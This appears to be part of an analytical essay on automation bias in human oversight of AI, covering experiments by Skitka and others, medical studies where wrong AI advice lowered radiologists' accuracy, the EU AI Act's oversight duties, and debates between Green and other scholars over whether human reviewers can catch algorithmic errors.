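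In their review, Romeo and Conti describe omission and commission errors much as Mosier and Skitka's 1996 chapter did, but they credit a later textbook and cite nothing by either psychologist. Skitka's experiments were too old to be among the 35, but ignoring them altogether affects one of the review's conclusions. Romeo and Conti write that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy, relying on the hiring study and an earlier review. But the hiring study did not require anyone to justify a decision, whereas Skitka's 2000 experiment did, and accountability for accuracy reduced errors.

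### When the AI is wrong

Two medical experiments in the review show how far accuracy can fall. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing an AI system's rating. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The physicians saw no automated diagnosis, one diagnosis or several, and a single diagnosis was wrong half the time.

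| Readers | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Highly experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |

These drops probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists' comparison figures come from scans that the AI rated correctly, and its ratings presumably corrected some readings that the radiologists would have got wrong alone. The drop therefore combines the loss of that help with the effect of being misled. For the electrocardiograms, Romeo and Conti don't say whether the comparison figures come from readings with a correct diagnosis or with none. Skitka's student experiment is easier to interpret because one group worked without an aid.

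Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists use an AI system to look for aneurysms in brain scans. The system's false alarms affected their diagnoses, although the most experienced readers were still the most accurate and consistent. The sample was very small, though, and a false fire warning had fooled nearly all the airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's research.

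According to the review, less experienced radiologists in the mammogram study made more commission errors, which here meant accepting a rating that was too high. All three groups made similar numbers of omission errors. These terms fit this setting less well than they fit a cockpit. Skitka's aid could fail to prompt the user, but an AI system that rates every scan always gives advice, and a rating that is too low is as much a wrong instruction as one that is too high. The omission errors in this study are therefore not comparable to hers.

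The 35 studies also measure automation bias in different ways. Most count how often people agree with wrong advice, which includes mistakes they would have made anyway. Others measure how often people change their answers to match the AI's, or how much weight they give its advice, but it is sensible to move toward advice that is usually right. To show overreliance, a study has to compare how often people accept the advice with how often they should.

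Explanations of AI advice, which many designers hope will prompt better checking, have had mixed results. In a personnel selection task with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not prevent wrong advice from doing harm. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps showing the areas behind the AI's suggestion improved accuracy only when the suggestion was correct. This is not very surprising, since an explanation from the same system as the advice provides no independent evidence. Using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, which fits Skitka's view that people skip checks to save effort.

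### Accepting some advice and rejecting the rest

Some experiments found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts, with a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In one study, the 904 participants were more inclined to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch teacher with a similar score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it matches their stereotypes. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants in a study run soon after a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm.

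Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, but this conflicts with Skitka's work less than it seems to. They tested whether people favor an algorithm over a human adviser, while her flight experiment tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Someone could trust both kinds of adviser equally and stop checking the advice of either. Skitka's scenario studies also found no general preference for computers.

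Selective adherence is a separate problem for oversight. A reviewer who shares an AI system's bias against a group will tend to approve its unfair recommendations and question its fair ones.

In two smaller studies, of 124 police officers and 114 people making mental health diagnoses, participants were also more willing to accept AI recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. Romeo and Conti report this as confirmation bias, but it could be reasonable, since a professional who is usually right has grounds to doubt conflicting advice. We can't tell whether the participants' doubt was excessive without knowing how accurate they and the AI were.

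People also reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake override it even though it outperforms human judgment. What people say about AI poorly predicts whether they will reject its advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI but relied on it anyway.

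In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2021) cites evidence that American judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Encouraging these judges to be more skeptical of algorithms could make matters worse.

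### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names only the danger of relying too much on AI. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people overseeing such a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

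The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, which must design and supply it so that this awareness is possible. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what training reviewers receive. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although Article 26(2) does not mention it.

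Laux and Ruschemeier think a paragraph in the provider's manual would not be enough to satisfy Article 14, because the Article requires oversight to be effective. Skitka's results support them, since a general warning did not stop her students from following most of the aid's wrong instructions. Her lesson on the two kinds of error probably helped, however. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that measures such as a lighter workload could reduce errors without making anyone more aware of them.

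They also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its system to encourage reviewers to reject more of its output. Reviewers would then throw out some good recommendations, which would harm both deployers and the people the decisions concern.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that the reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine records such as the time a reviewer spent on each case. Psychologists could use those records to identify a reviewer who approved a file in two seconds, but not one who opened every necessary reading without taking it in, as some students did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

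Article 6(3) exempts certain systems from these duties if they pose no significant risk, including some that are not meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already completed. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system even if its provider only meant it to support them.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. In the text adopted in 2024, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. That could exempt many of the authorities most likely to use the technology.

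Pairs in Skitka's crew experiment made about as many errors as individuals, but applying that result to the two-person rule is an inference. Her pairs watched one screen together, and one partner had arithmetic to do. Two officers who examine a match without knowing each other's answer should do better. They still start from the same suggested match, however, and a lookalike who fools one may fool the other. Each may also take less care because someone else will check. The word "separately" in the rule therefore matters a great deal, because if the second officer simply countersigns the first one's decision, the arrangement is much closer to Skitka's crews.

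None of these oversight duties applies as of December 2026. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

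### Whether to rely on human reviewers

Green doubts that better wording would fix such rules. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that most research shows people can't do what these policies require of them. He also concluded that the policies cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

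One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to consult a score that can't change a sentence, and that if the score can change one, the judge's discretion hasn't removed the court's doubts about its accuracy.

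Green's other main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

Green cites Skitka's 1999 experiment several times. He reports her two kinds of error correctly, but two other citations are less sound. He cites the experiment to support the claim that automation may change the types of error people make "rather than reducing overall errors". Her students with the aid made new errors, but they performed better overall than those without it. He also cites the experiment for the claim that training cannot eliminate automation bias. It did not compare kinds of training, but her later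 crew experiment did, and those results support his claim.

Leaving out the aid's overall benefit matters more, because people can oversee a system badly and still do better with it than without it. Green acknowledges that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, and that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This evidence is stronger support for his proposal to test each arrangement than for his general pessimism. Part of his argument doesn't depend on error rates, since he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with an accurate system and excellent reviewers.

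Laux and Ruschemeier would keep human oversight and make the law's demands more specific. They want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They cite Skitka's 2000 accountability experiment twice, once to show that automation bias is an old finding and once as an example of experimental research. They cite it fairly but don't mention its result, which is directly relevant to what a deployer could do.

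Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also favor improving oversight. They agree with Green that putting a person in charge can't prevent every accident, but they regard automation bias as a manageable problem of training, design and organization. Their report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommends setting standards for what users must understand, keeping designs consistent, and reviewing an organization's policies whenever its technology changes.

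Their most useful case compares two similar American missile defense systems. The Army ran its Patriot system in automatic mode by default and trained operators with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents that killed three people. In some of them, a person had confirmed the wrong target. The Navy let sailors make more of the decisions on its AEGIS system and taught them that parts of it could fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

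Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizations can shape how much people rely on a system, and that neither approach is safe on its own. This is plausible, but a few disasters can't show which policy leads to fewer errors. The incidents happened 15 years apart in different wars, and the comparison leaves out how often each system's operators made the right decision. Skitka's experiments provide the kind of controlled evidence this case lacks, and they suggest that we should expect only modest benefits from training.

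The Georgetown report makes little use of that evidence. It credits the distinction between omission and commission errors to a later author, and cites Mosier and Skitka's 1998 study of pilots only once. The citation follows a sentence claiming that experienced users can over-rely on a badly designed system and that people often blame the software after accidents with self-driving vehicles. The study supports the first claim but has no apparent connection to the second.

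### Checking without gauges

All of these proposals face the difficulty that people who review AI output seldom have a source they know is right to check it against. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so they could settle any disagreement with the aid by looking at the relevant gauge. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but still has to interpret it, and the AI's interpretation may be better.

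In some work, nobody can be certain what the right answer is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if it selects women at at least 80% of the rate for men. Suppose it chooses four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. A reviewer could therefore calculate the rates correctly and still not know whether the system had made a mistake.

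To verify automated advice, Skitka's students had to compare two displays, while a recruiter using AI may have to read the applications again. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and that agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff who must then check them. If a proper check takes as long as the original task, the employer loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and so has a reason not to encourage checking.

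Having another source to check may also change what people do when they lose trust. When the students in Manzey and colleagues' research saw their aid fail, they could turn to reliable readings. A reviewer without such readings can respond to a failure only by accepting less advice, including good advice. This might help explain why a visible mistake made those students more careful but led to algorithm aversion in other studies.

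The AI Act describes automation bias only as relying too much on a system's output, so its description could cover a reviewer who had no contrary evidence to consult. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias.

Reviewers of AI don't necessarily make more errors than the students in Skitka's study did, since many have longer than ten seconds to decide and no joystick to operate. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in medical tasks even when people had nothing else to attend to. Giving reviewers fewer distractions is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

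People can check an AI's answer against their own if they decide before seeing it. In a study of 199 participants choosing ingredient substitutes, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Together, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own opinion.

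A first opinion is a poor substitute for a gauge because it may be wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who decided first sometimes held too firmly to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and trusted the AI too much when it agreed. An employer would need cases with known answers to find out whether deciding first helps in its workplace. A hospital can use old scans for which a biopsy later settled the diagnosis. A company choosing whom to interview has no equivalent because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.
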